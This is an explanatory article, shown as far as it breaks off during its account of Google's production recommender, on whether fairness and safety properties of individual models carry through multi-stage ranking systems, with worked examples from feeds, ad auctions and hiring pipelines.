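# Do the Safety Properties of Individual Models Survive in Production Ranking Systems?

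## How a ranking stack works and what it means for safety to survive it

Platforms choose social media posts, search results, product recommendations and online advertisements in much the same way. A platform holds millions or billions of items and has about a second, often less, to pick a few for one person. Its best models are too slow to score every item in that time, so it uses a ranking stack, a chain of models and rules in which fast steps remove most of the items and slower steps put the rest in order. Each model or rule is a component, usually with its own team, objective and tests. Instagram alone runs more than 1,000 machine-learning models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), and their outputs determine what fills the feed, which comments surface and which notifications count as important.

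A safety property is a stated requirement on the ranking stack's output, such as "users see no fraudulent advertisements" or "both groups get equal exposure." Exposure is the attention a group of items receives, computed from their positions in the ranking. Engineers can often show on test data that a single component meets such a requirement, but the whole stack may still fail to meet it. A property composes if the whole system is guaranteed to have it whenever every component does. Some properties compose, but many don't. Much of the best evidence concerns fairness between groups, so conclusions about fraud, violence or other harms rest on fewer studies.

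### One request, from the pool to the screen

When someone opens an app, the first stage, retrieval, cuts the pool to hundreds or thousands of candidates. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a common design, a pair of neural networks called two towers. One network turns the user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each item. Training pushes the two lists close together when the user is likely to engage with the item. Because the system can compute the item lists in advance, it can search billions of items quickly. But neither network can use information about how the user has treated items similar to the candidate, which is usually the most useful information.

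So retrieval roughly predicts what the later stages would choose, and often predicts something narrower. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024), a study from LinkedIn, notes that engineers often design retrieval to find as many likely clicks as possible under tight limits on time and memory, and that a separate team may run it. *OneTrans-V2* (ByteDance's Global E-Commerce Recommendation Foundation Team, 2026) describes a retrieval stage that had split into several channels, one for clicks and orders and others for discovery or advertising, each with its own model.

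A policy filter removes items that break the platform's rules. Its team tries to catch violations without removing too much legitimate material, while others are responsible for engagement. The filter's place in the chain varies. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, Facebook first removes posts already flagged under the Community Standards. A lightweight model then keeps about 500 posts, and "integrity processes" reduce the distribution of problematic ones. This is demotion, which lowers an item's score instead of removing it. For Instagram Explore, Meta described filtering and demotion by integrity scores as part of the final step, after ranking.

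The surviving candidates go to the rankers, models that predict what the user will do with each item. Explore had two. Meta trained the lighter one to guess which items the heavier one would place near the top. The heavier one looked at about 100 candidates and predicted the probability of a click, a like, a tap on "see less" and so on. The stack then has to turn these predictions into one number, and the usual way is a weighted sum:

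**score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …**

Explore's version adds terms for clicks and likes and subtracts one for "see less". Hsu and colleagues list Meta, LinkedIn, Microsoft, X, Snapchat, Pinterest and Spotify as companies that state or suggest that they use some variant of this formula. An alternative is to multiply the predictions, in which case one prediction close to zero gives the item a low score, whereas in a sum the other terms can make up for it.

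The weights used to combine predictions matter as much as the models that make them. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniRec*, a paper from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, that the combining step, not the prediction model, determines which items survive a stage. One of their illustrative formulas gives a weight of 1.5 to a click, 2 to a like and 3 to a long view. In an invented example, a video with predicted rates of 40%, 5% and 10% for those three actions scores 1.0 and loses to a video with rates of 20%, 5% and 30%, which scores 1.3. If the long-view weight drops from 3 to 1, the scores become 0.8 and 0.7, and the first video wins. The predictions haven't changed, so any test of the prediction model would return the same result as before.

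Advertisements go through ranking stages of their own and then compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula in full:

**total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user does what the advertiser wants, such as buying something or installing an app. The quality score draws on feedback from people who hid the ad and on signs of poor quality such as sensational language. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) lists the same three components. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter version, in which the total is an advertiser bid plus a "quality bid". The advertiser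 bid represents what showing the ad once is worth to the advertiser.

In a made-up example, one advertiser bids $20 per purchase with a predicted rate of 0.5% and a quality score of 0.01, for a total of 0.11. A rival bids $8 with a rate of 1.5% and a quality score of 0.02, for a total of 0.14. The lower bid wins, which Instagram tells its users can happen. But if the first advertiser raises its bid to $30, its total becomes 0.16 and the lower-quality ad wins. A high enough bid can therefore offset poor quality in this formula. Enough predicted likes can likewise outweigh the "see less" term in the Explore score, so only a filter can exclude an item outright.

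The last checks apply to the whole list. *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes a final pass over Facebook's feed that kept several videos from appearing in a row. Explore had a similar rule against consecutive posts from one author.

### Why the parts have different owners

*TGR* (2026), one of several recent papers on replacing this design, describes separately optimised stages as the industry's common blueprint for a decade, and acknowledges that they are modular and convenient to operate. A retrieval engineer trying to search a billion items in milliseconds and an integrity team dealing with new kinds of abuse could not do their work if every change needed the other's approval. Meta reports that better tooling increased Instagram's model launches from a few a week to more than ten.

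The division has drawbacks, which the companies acknowledge. The basic one, according to *UniSGR* (2026), is that the cascade optimises each module for a local subtask rather than the end result. Before Instagram had a central registry, teams kept separate records of their live models, if any, and an engineer dealing with an incident had to ask a model's owner what the model was for.

In a small experiment, Kong and colleagues fixed the weights at Kuaishou's ranking stage and tried about 2,600 combinations of weights at the stage before it, measuring on 10,000 real requests how well the two stages agreed about the order of items. The best agreement came from a formula different from the ranking stage's. The two stages receive different candidates and make predictions of different quality, so identical rules produce different orderings. The experiment tested consistency, not safety, but it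 suggests that a well-tested rule may behave differently when copied to another part of a stack.

Some newer systems merge the stages. *OneTrans-V2* runs retrieval and two ranking stages as tasks of a single model, and ByteDance credits it with a 9.74% rise in the value of goods sold. Merging the stages removes some boundaries between teams, but policy filtering remains outside the shared model.

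### Three kinds of safety property

The simplest kind of safety property is a rule about each item, such as that every item shown must be free of fraud or graphic violence. Such a rule survives any later stage that only removes items, because if every item in a set obeys the rule, so does every item in any subset, however it is chosen. Kong and colleagues describe the cascade this way, as a series of nested sets in which each stage keeps the top-scoring items it received. The rule must depend only on the item, not on who is looking at it or what appears next to it, and the item must not change after the filter checks it.

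The filter's guarantee fails when a later stage adds items that the filter never checked. Facebook's feed combines posts from friends and followed pages, suggested posts, and advertisements, each supplied by a different system. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, suggested posts must meet both the Community Standards and a further set of Recommendation Guidelines. Meta's companion description of posts from friends mentions only the Community Standards. So even if every item from the recommender meets the Recommendation Guidelines, the feed a user sees may include items that don't. Adding items is less of a problem when it happens before filtering. Facebook's 2021 system, as Lada and colleagues describe it, returned unseen posts from earlier sessions to the pool before the integrity processes ran.

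A comparison between groups behaves quite differently. Timmaraju and colleagues set out two standard definitions. Demographic parity requires that members of each group have the same chance of receiving an outcome. Equal opportunity requires the same chance among those who qualify for it. Both concern proportions, and removing items changes proportions. If half of 100 candidate posts come from women and half from men, a ranker can still fill the top ten places with nine posts by men. The candidate set passed and the screen fails, although nothing was added. (Mathematicians have proved that fair parts can make an unfair whole even under generous assumptions.)

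The third kind concerns how a model behaves when it writes text, such as a language model that summarises search results. It might require that the model invents no facts, or that it doesn't promote a product without disclosing that the promotion is paid. Testers check this on a sample of prompts. In a live stack, retrieval chooses the documents that go into the prompt, and these may be very different from the ones used in testing. The argument from nested sets doesn't help either, because the model's answer is a new item, written after any filter on the candidates has run.

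### A filter that works and a feed that is no cleaner

Real filters miss some violations, so in practice a rule about each item becomes a violation rate. If every item in a set follows a rule, so does every item in any subset, but the violation rate can be higher in a subset than in the full set. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000,000 items, 1% are harmful, or 10,000. A filter removes 98% of the harmful items and nothing else, which leaves 200 harmful items among 990,200, or about 0.02%. A ranker is then 50 times as likely to show a harmful item as a harmless one. The 200 harmful items therefore get as much exposure as 10,000 harmless ones would, and with 990,000 harmless items in the pool, they make up 1% of what users see. This is the same share as in the unfiltered pool, even though the filter's 98% catch rate was measured correctly.

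The figure of 50 follows from the filter's miss rate. A filter that misses a fraction *m* of harmful items loses its whole advantage over the raw pool once the ranker favours harmful items by a factor of 1/*m*. That factor is 10 for a filter that catches 90% of harmful items and 1,000 for one that catches 99.9%.

The filter still helps, because without it the same ranker would have filled about a third of the feed with harmful items. But we can't infer how harmful the feed will be from the filter's score alone, because the score contains no information about which items the ranker favors. A ranker can promote harmful items without selecting for harm itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* describes predicted engagement as the main objective of almost every social media recommender. If the harmful items that get past a filter also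 attract clicks, a ranker that predicts clicks accurately will move them up the feed. The size of this effect on a real platform has to be measured.

### Testing a model and observing a system

The filter's 98% comes from a model-level test, which measures one component on fixed inputs, apart from the rest of the stack. The 1% is a measure of system-level behaviour, which is what the whole stack shows to real users and how that affects them.

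Instagram's monitoring is a good example of serious component-level measurement. Meta tracks calibration and normalised entropy for each prediction a model makes. Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Meta computes it as the predicted click rate divided by the actual rate, so 1 is perfect. Normalised entropy compares the model's errors with those of a predictor that always guesses the average rate. Lower is better, and 1 means the model does no better than that predictor. Meta considers a model stable only if all its predictions stay within healthy ranges on both measures.

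Meta built these measures to catch faulty predictions, and they revealed problems that teams had missed, but they are of little use for judging safety. A model that predicts a 2% click rate for everyone has perfect calibration overall even if the true rate is 3% for one group and 1% for another of the same size. A model can also predict clicks on fraudulent ads very accurately.

Fixed inputs are another limitation, because inputs change in a live stack. Explore's engineers could retrain their rankers every hour. Any such update can cause drift in parts of the stack that nobody has touched. Drift is a change over time in a component's inputs, outputs or effective objective. Hsu and colleagues note that platforms need an A/B test for retrieval settings and score weights, which is a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of the system.

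A component with a simple, known effect can still surprise its owners once real users interact with it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates this with a simulation of a post spreading through a social network. Demoting the post to cut each user's chance of seeing it by 10% hardly changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold.

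## Proofs that fair parts can make an unfair whole

Most theorems relevant to ranking stacks are about fairness. In them, a component is a rule that gives each person some chance of an outcome, such as seeing a job advertisement. The theorems assume that every component meets its own fairness standard perfectly. Real models fall short of this, but even under this assumption the combined system can be unfair.

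### Two definitions of fairness

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for a task get similar chances. To make this exact, someone has to supply a distance D(u, v) between any two people u and v. It is 0 if they are equally suited to the task and 1 if they are as different as possible. A component that gives them chances p(u) and p(v) is individually fair if, for every pair,

**|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)**

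Two equally qualified programmers must have the same chance of seeing an ad for a programming job. If their qualifications differ by 0.1, their chances may differ by up to ten percentage points. Each task has its own measure of the distance between people, so the same two people may be identical as programmers but far apart as grocery customers.

Equal opportunity instead compares the success rates of qualified people in each group. This is easier to check because it needs only group labels and a record of who qualified, whereas most tasks have no agreed measure of how similar two people are. But it constrains only averages, so a system can pass while some members of a group do very badly.

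### Two fair advertisers and one slot

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses online advertising as its main example. Two advertisers compete for one slot on a person's screen. Each decides whether to bid using a rule that is fair for its own task. If both bid, a tie-breaking rule picks the winner, which in an auction is usually the higher bidder.

Their main theorem is that for any two tasks with nontrivial distances, some individually fair bidding rules become unfair when they compete, whatever the tie-breaking rule. A distance is nontrivial if it places at least one pair of people somewhere between identical and maximally different.

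The proof is short in the simplest case, where the first advertiser always wins. Take two people, u and v, who are equally suited to the second ad. The second advertiser must bid for both with the same chance, q. The first advertiser sees a real difference between them and bids with chances p(u) and p(v), which its own distance allows. The second ad appears only when the first advertiser stays out, so u sees it with chance (1 − p(u)) × q and v with chance (1 − p(v)) × q. The gap between them is

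**q × (p(v) − p(u))**

ignoring the sign. Fairness for the second task requires a gap of zero, and the gap is zero only if the second advertiser never bids or the first one treats u and v alike. The full proof also covers people who differ on both tasks and tie-breaking rules that are random or vary from person to person. In those cases Dwork and Ilvento start with a rule that already uses up the whole difference its distance allows, and choose the competitor's chances so that competition stretches it further.

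In a made-up example, groups P and Q are the same size and equally qualified for a job. The job advertiser bids for everyone. A grocery company has an 80% chance of bidding for each member of P and a 20% chance for each member of Q, because people in P are much more likely to want deliveries. That is fair for groceries if the distance between the two groups as customers is at least 0.6. The grocery company bids more than the job advertiser, so it wins whenever it bids. The job ad then reaches 20% of P and 80% of Q. An auditor who inspected either advertiser alone would find nothing wrong.

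The job advertiser could fix this by itself, but only with a bidding rule that discriminates against Q when tested alone. If it bid for everyone in P and a quarter of the people in Q, its ad would reach 20% of each group. Dwork and Ilvento make the general point that a component that looks unfair in isolation may be the right one for a fair system. A model-level test can therefore reject a component that would make the system fair, as well as approve one that would make it unfair.

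Equal group averages can also hide the exclusion of a subgroup, which they illustrate with new mothers. For example, suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, 40 of the women are new mothers, and a home-goods company outbids everyone for those 40. A job advertiser that bids for 60% of each group reaches 60 men and 36 women. If it notices the disparity and starts bidding for every woman, it reaches 60 men and 60 women. This satisfies equal opportunity by gender, but the advertiser still reaches no new mothers. It may be unable to notice this, because the law may forbid an employer to collect data on who is a parent.

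### Choosing the task before looking at the person

Dwork and Ilvento propose a repair called RandomizeThenClassify. The platform first picks one task at random, using the same probabilities for every person, and then checks whether that task's advertiser wants the slot. An ad's chance of appearing is therefore the chance that its task is picked times the chance that its advertiser bids. Since the first chance is the same for everyone, the gap between any two people's chances of seeing the ad can only shrink, and a rule that was fair alone stays fair. The same method also restores fairness under the group definitions.

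With a fair coin, the example changes as follows.

| | Job ad, P | Job ad, Q | Grocery ad, P | Grocery ad, Q | Empty, P | Empty, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery company always wins | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin chooses the task first | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The job ad now reaches half of each group, but a quarter of all slots stay empty and the grocery ad loses half its audience. If the platform offered the empty slots to the job advertiser, as it would naturally want to, the unfairness would return, with the job ad reaching 60% of P and 90% of Q. The method works only because the competitor's interest in a person does not affect whether the job ad gets its turn.

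The platform can run this method without the advertisers' cooperation, and they need not share data or objectives. But the method ignores bids when it picks the task, even though an auction is meant to sell slots to the highest bidder. In a small simulation, it cut the value of the allocation by about 50%, or about 40% after the researchers raised every probability of bidding by a tenth. Dwork and Ilvento concede that practical adoption will probably require a less wasteful method.

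### Several hurdles and limited places

Components can also combine through a logical OR or AND. A student needs only one college to accept her, which is an OR, but she needs both a place and the money to take it up, which is an AND. The stages of a ranking stack combine through an AND, because an item has to get through retrieval and every later cut.

Suppose one stage passes two candidates with chances of 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.4 is the largest gap that fairness allows between two people this similar. If the candidates must pass two such stages, which decide independently, their chances fall to 0.81 and 0.25. The gap is now 0.56, which exceeds the limit even though each stage is fair. Gaps can also widen under an OR, where one acceptance is enough. If two colleges each independently accept one student with a chance of 0.5 and another with a chance of 0.01, the students' chances of at least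 one acceptance are 0.75 and about 0.02, so a gap of 0.49 becomes 0.73. With enough colleges, the gap shrinks again because both students become almost certain to be accepted somewhere. For this reason, Dwork and Ilvento expect this problem to be minor in advertising, where people get many chances to see an ad, provided that nobody is systematically excluded.

Part of the difficulty comes from measuring unfairness as the difference between two probabilities. Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, points out that a test based on this difference becomes easy to pass when all the probabilities are small. Most items in a ranking system have almost no chance of reaching a given screen. If one post has a one-in-a-million chance and another has a one-in-100,000 chance, the second is ten times as likely to appear, but the difference is less than 0.00001.

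Mossé instead limits the ratio between two people's chances and proves how these limits combine. Under an AND they multiply, so two stages that each allow a ratio of 1.2 allow at most 1.44 together. Under an OR the combined limit is the largest of the individual limits. These bounds are the best possible, and engineers can use them to choose limits for each component that meet an overall target. But the bounds assume that the components' random choices are independent. They also don't cover competition for a slot, where one ad appears because another advertiser stayed out.

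When places are limited, even a single fair component can produce unfair results, because accepting one person leaves fewer places for others. Dwork and Ilvento describe a bank whose fair model sorts loan applications into bins. The loan officers see only the bins, but their software lists applications by surname. If the money runs out, applicants whose surnames come early in the alphabet do better. Shuffling the list first solves this. The bank takes people in random order, applies the fair rule to each, and stops when the places are full (or accepts everyone left, if only just enough people remain to fill them). The proof pairs each ordering with the one in which two given people swap positions, and shows that across each pair their chances differ by no more than the original rule allowed. If an adversary controls the order and the number of people isn't known in advance, no fair method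 exists.

Group quotas can make the conflict unavoidable. Suppose a system must pick 20 people from two groups with the same spread of ability, 10 people in group A and 50 in group B. If half the places must go to A, everyone in A is picked, while equally able people in B have an average chance of 20%. An equal-exposure rule for two groups of very different sizes would create the same conflict.

### When fairness carries through a pipeline

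In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) look for conditions under which a sequence of fair stages is fair overall. Their standard is an approximate form of equal opportunity. A decision meets it at level 1 + ε if qualified members of the minority are at least 1 + ε times as likely to succeed as qualified members of the majority. When ε is zero, they must be at least as likely to succeed. A larger ε is meant to compensate for earlier bias.

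Take a company that interviews some applicants and hires some of those. Bower and colleagues prove that the factors of the two stages multiply if three conditions hold:

- The interview stage meets its factor among people who are qualified for the job.
- The hiring stage meets its factor among qualified people who got an interview.
- Nobody gets hired without an interview.

The proof is short. Nobody is hired without an interview, so a qualified person's chance of being hired is the chance of an interview times the chance of being hired after one. The interview condition bounds the first chance and the hiring condition bounds the second. In the paper's example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, all equally qualified, compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. Without any adjustment, the company would hire 0.2 minority applicants on average. A factor of three raises this to 0.5, whether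 the company applies it at the interview stage or the hiring stage. Small shortfalls multiply in the same way, so a group that has 90% of the other group's chance at each of three stages ends up with about 73% of its overall chance.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the interview stage has to be fair among people qualified for the job, but its own team will usually test it on people qualified for an interview. Suppose each group has 100 people who could do the job, and 90 in the majority but only 45 in the minority have a polished CV, perhaps because nobody showed the others how to write one. The first stage interviews everyone with a polished CV, and the second hires every interviewee who can do the job. Each stage accepts everyone it considers qualified, whichever group they belong to, yet the company hires 90% of the able majority candidates and 45% of the able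 minority candidates.

A retrieval stage that selects for likely clicks is in a similar position if the ranker after it predicts something else, such as completed job applications. The later stage can't always correct unfairness from the first stage. Bower and colleagues note that if the first stage lets through only one or two minority candidates, hiring all of them won't make the result fair.

Agreement between stages doesn't solve the problem either. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) studies a common policy in which an algorithm must shortlist equal numbers of men and women and an unbiased manager then hires the candidates she rates highest. In the paper's model, men and women are equally good on average, but more men apply, so the algorithm has to accept lower scores from women to fill half the shortlist with them. If the manager's ratings are unrelated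 to the algorithm's scores, half the hires are women. The policy's effect shrinks as the correlation between the ratings and the scores grows. If they match exactly, the extra women on the shortlist are the ones the manager ranks lowest, and the policy doesn't change who gets hired.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis tested this in simulations built on nearly 800,000 real applications to eight technology firms, and found that the balanced shortlist made little difference for some types of job. The result is a concern for ranking stacks, which often train an early stage to imitate a later one, as Meta did with the lighter ranker in Instagram Explore. If the theorem carries over, a balance requirement on the early stage will have the least effect when that stage imitates the later one most closely. As a remedy, Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose shortlisting candidates whom the manager would probably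 overlook but who are still competitive by her standards. This requires the first-stage team to know a good deal about the second stage.

### Stages that depend on who else got through

All these pipelines judge each person separately at the second stage. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) drops that assumption, and the resulting unfairness is much worse. For example, a company might pick a team fairly and later promote its best performer, so each person's chance of promotion depends on who else is on the team.

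Their counterexample needs only two stages. Suppose a company has four equally able employees and flips a coin to choose either Ann and Bob or Carol and Dan as a team. The manager promotes both members if the team is Ann and Bob, and neither if it is Carol and Dan. The selection is fair because each employee has a 50% chance of being chosen. The promotion decision is fair within each team because teammates are treated the same. But once chosen, Ann is certain to be promoted and Carol is certain not to be. Their chances should be equal because they are equally able, yet the gap is as large as possible.

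A company could produce the same pattern with good intentions by putting a more experienced colleague on every team with a minority employee, as a mentor, and then always promoting the strongest member. Similarly, a feed's retrieval stage might give posts from two groups of authors the same chance of becoming candidates, while posts from one group mostly arrive alongside viral videos. A test of retrieval would show equal chances, and a test of the ranker on any one candidate set might show nothing wrong.

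Dwork and colleagues call this stage-by-stage checking "naive auditing" and show that it can miss systematic unfairness. Auditing the whole pipeline as a single unit would catch this case, but they consider that an impractical way to design a pipeline. It gives no guidance to the team building a particular stage, and any later change to a stage invalidates the result.

One proposed compromise is for the later team to commit to a policy that limits how differently it may treat similar people when they are grouped with different candidates. The earlier team then designs its selection so that similar people are also grouped with similar candidates, and the combination is fair for every scoring method the policy allows. If the policy requires that swapping one person for a similar one changes the scores only a little, fairly simple selection methods are enough, and the later team can keep changing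 its scoring within the policy. If later scores ignore the other candidates, the problem doesn't arise. Some policies are so loose that no selection method works. The two stages therefore can't be designed independently, though the teams may only need to share a description of the policy.

Some systems lack even that much communication. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes seven stages divided among employers, agency analysts and a matching platform. The agency can't see how the platform ranks people, analysts don't record the keywords they choose, and there is no feedback loop that would reveal discrimination at the end of the process.

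Splitting an audit by time can also hide bias. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) examines monitors that keep decisions fair over fixed periods, and proves that periods with no bias can combine into a record with nearly the maximum bias. Suppose a system accepts all 100 applicants in one week, 99 of them from group Q, and rejects all 100 in the next, 99 of them from group P. The system treats both groups identically within each week, yet over the two weeks it accepts 99% of Q and 1% of P. Fair periods combine into a fair record if both groups appear equally often in each period, but the paper shows that even a tiny imbalance can break this guarantee.

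### What worst-case proofs leave open

These proofs are mostly existence theorems. Dwork and Ilvento prove that *some* pair of fair advertisers produces an unfair result, so fair components do not guarantee a fair system. They acknowledge that this does not show whether a particular system is unfair, or by how much, but argue that the problem is probably common.

Their evidence for that was a toy simulation. They randomly generated 100 students, each with separate levels of suitability for a seminar and for a free pizza lunch at the same hour, and trained a fair invitation rule for each event. When the seminar always took priority, 23% of pairs of students had chances of getting pizza that differed by more than fairness allowed. The excess averaged about six percentage points, and the largest in a run was typically 35 points. When a coin toss settled the conflicts, the violations were about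 half as large but affected both events. These numbers depend on the setup, which was prone to violations because the researchers optimised each rule to favour the best-suited students as far as fairness allowed.

In a Google recommender, fairness fixes to separate parts did make the whole system fairer, while auditors of Meta's housing ads measured skewed delivery. The proofs help explain the difference by identifying what has to be measured. In the auction example, the gap depends on how much the competing advertiser's interest varies among people equally suited to the job, which the platform can measure but the job advertiser can't.

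*OxEnsemble* (2025) gives conditions under which fairness carries over from individual models to a group of models that make the same decision together. Roughly, the group must be more often confidently right than confidently wrong within each relevant part of the population. But retrieval, ranking and an auction each make a different decision, so the theorem gives little assurance that a system combining them will be fair.

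There is less theory outside fairness. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves formally that two AI agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. In its deliberately minimal counterexample, the forbidden capability requires two others, and each agent has one of them. The counterexample shows that checking agents separately cannot guarantee safety in general. It does not establish how often a policy filter and a ranker that each pass their own tests will together show someone a fraudulent ad.

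## A Google recommender where separate fixes did add up

Dwork and Ilvento proved that fair components can produce an unfair system, but their proofs don't show how often this happens in practice. In *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2021), Wang, Thain and colleagues, all at Google, studied a large production recommender, which the paper doesn't name. They corrected three scoring models independently, and most of the unfairness in the final ranking disappeared. This is the main evidence that a property of individual models can survive when they are combined in practice, though it covers one system and only part of a ranking stack.

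### Four books

The paper opens with an example in which composition fails. A site ranks books by expected rating, the chance that a user clicks on a book times the rating the user would give it after clicking. Separate models predict the click and the rating. The site needs both predictions because ranking by clicks alone rewards clickbait, while ranking by ratings alone promotes books that look unappealing.

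| | Book 1, non-white author | Book 2, non-white author | Book 3, white author | Book 4, white author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Either model alone would rank the non-white authors first and last and the white authors second and third. If the top two places get the same attention as each other, and so do the bottom two, both groups get equal attention. But multiplying the two models' scores puts both white authors on top, because their books have two middling scores, while the other books each have a high score and a low one, which give a smaller product.

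A test of either model would miss the problem, because it comes from how the two scores pair up within each book.

### Two ways to measure the gap

The exposure gap compares how much attention two groups of items get from their positions. Wang and colleagues give an item at position *r* an exposure of 1/*r*^0.65 in their experiments, so first place counts for 1, second for 0.64 and fourth for 0.41. They add up each group's exposure and compute

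**exposure gap = |exposure of A − exposure of B| ÷ (exposure of A + exposure of B)**

A gap of 0 means equal exposure, and a gap of 1 means one group gets all of it. Each of the two book models has a gap of 0.11 in favour of the non-white authors, because first place gets so much exposure, but combining them produces a ranking with a gap of 0.29 in favour of the white authors.

Unlike the exposure gap, the pairwise accuracy gap accounts for whether users want the items. It uses pairs of items, one from each group, where the user clicked on one and not the other. For pairs where the user clicked on the group A item, group A's accuracy is the share in which the system had ranked that item higher. Group B's accuracy is defined the same way, and the gap is the difference between the two. If the system ranks the clicked item higher 60% of the time for A and 75% for B, the gap is 0.15.

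This metric comes from an earlier Google paper, *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019). People click more on items that appear higher up, so ordinary click logs partly reflect the old ranking. To avoid this, Google showed two randomly chosen candidates in positions two and three, in random order, for a small share of requests.

A model can be perfectly calibrated within each group and still have a large pairwise gap, as Beutel and colleagues prove with an example. Suppose users click on 3% of group A's items and 2% of group B's, and a model predicts 3% for every A item and 2% for every B item. It then ranks every A item above every B item, including the B items that users would have preferred.

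### When equal treatment survives multiplication

Wang and colleagues prove that, under a symmetry condition, a ranking system gives groups equal exposure if each of its models does. They take logarithms of the scores, which turns the product into a sum. They also treat exposure as having two levels, higher for the top half of the list and lower for the bottom half. Two groups of the same size then get equal exposure if their scores have the same median, because half of each group scores above that median and half below.

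Even when each component has equal medians for both groups, the medians of the combined scores can differ, because medians don't add the way averages do. In a symmetric distribution the median equals the average, so the theorem requires the log scores to be symmetric within each group, both for each component and for their sum. Each component's equal medians then imply equal averages, which stay equal when the components are added, so the combined score also has equal medians.

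The theorem doesn't apply to the four books because their medians differ on the log scale. On that scale, the midpoint is 0.20 between 0.1 and 0.4, and about 0.24 between 0.2 and 0.3.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee only equalises the groups' median scores, not their spread. Suppose two groups of 100 items have the same median score, but group A's scores vary much more. Each group fills 50 of the top 100 places, but A could take all of the top ten, which matter far more than the rest on a real feed.

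For pairwise accuracy, agreement between the components matters most. If two components rank the same item higher in every pair, so does their product. The product is then right about the same pairs as each component, so if the components have no gap in pairwise accuracy, neither does the product.

When two components disagree, the combined ranking can have a gap even if neither component does. In one of the paper's examples, the clicked items from group A score 1 and 4 on the two components, or 4 and 1. The unclicked items from B score 2 and 3, or 3 and 2. Each component ranks half of these pairs correctly. The combined ranking multiplies the scores, which gives 4 for the clicked items and 6 for the unclicked ones, so it gets every pair wrong. The clicked items from B score 1 on both components or 4 on both, so their products are 1 and 16, and the unclicked items from A have products of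 6. Each component again ranks half of the pairs correctly, but this time so does the combined ranking, which leaves a gap of 0.5 between the groups.

The paper's result for full agreement is sound, but its more general condition for pairwise accuracy can't be right as printed. That condition requires the accuracy of the product to equal the sum of the two components' accuracies, which is impossible if both are above 50%.

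### Correcting scores before retraining models

The theory depends on how the scores are distributed, so Wang and colleagues propose "counterfactual testing," which uses a system's own logged scores. An engineer replaces one component's scores with corrected ones, leaves the other components as they are, recomputes the ranking and measures the gap again. This estimates how much fixing that component would improve the whole system, before anyone retrains a model.

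The main correction, distribution matching, gives each item in group B the score of the item with the same rank in group A. If A's items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and B's score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, then B's become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The order within each group stays the same. A second correction, normalisation, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

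Testing the components both separately and together is important. If two components are biased in opposite directions, correcting only one can make the whole system less fair.

The researchers first tried this on two synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 items per group. Group A averages 10 on component 1 and 5 on component 2, and group B averages 9 and 4. In one dataset, the two scores are independent. In the other, group B's scores are anti-correlated, so a B item that scores high on one component tends to score low on the other. The table shows the exposure gap after each correction, and a negative number means B gets more exposure.

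| Correction | Independent scores | Anti-correlated scores in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Match component 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Match component 2 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Match both | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| Normalise component 1 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Normalise component 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Normalise both | −0.03 | 0.39 |

With independent scores, matching both components nearly eliminates the gap. Matching component 2 helps more than matching component 1, because the 5 to 4 lead in component 2 is proportionally larger than the 10 to 9 lead in component 1.

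With anti-correlated scores, matching both still leaves a gap of 0.25. A difference in spread explains this better than the breach of the symmetry condition that Wang and colleagues suggest, since the distributions they describe are still close to symmetric. High and low scores partly cancel out in group B, so its combined scores bunch together, while A's vary about one and a half times as much. A therefore gets most of the top places even though the medians are similar.

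Normalising both components leaves a larger gap (0.39) than normalising either one alone (0.23 or 0.15), probably because the two scores are multiplied. Normalised scores are centred on zero, so below-average scores are negative, and multiplying two of them gives a positive number. An item two standard deviations below average on both components gets a combined score of 4, the same as an item two above average on both. About half of A's items have both scores on the same side of the average, compared with about a quarter of B's, so A's items rank at the top of the list.

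The same flaw probably affects the independent scores, where normalising both components seems to work. The exposure gap is close to zero there, but the worst items would be mixed in with the best. The gap doesn't show this because it doesn't account for what users want.

The team also tried the method on public data about 1,000 people in Germany, using an invented credit score that multiplied four attributes, such as age and loan size. The exposure gap between men and women was 0.22. Matching any one attribute reduced it to between 0.17 and 0.20, and matching all four reduced it to 0.07. Most of these attributes had roughly symmetric distributions, so the theorem predicts this result fairly well.

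### Three models in production

The production recommender has three main components, one that predicts clicks and two that predict different signs of user satisfaction. Before any correction, the system ranked the clicked item higher 58.6% of the time when it came from group A and 74.1% of the time when it came from group B, a pairwise accuracy gap of 0.155. The paper doesn't identify the groups.

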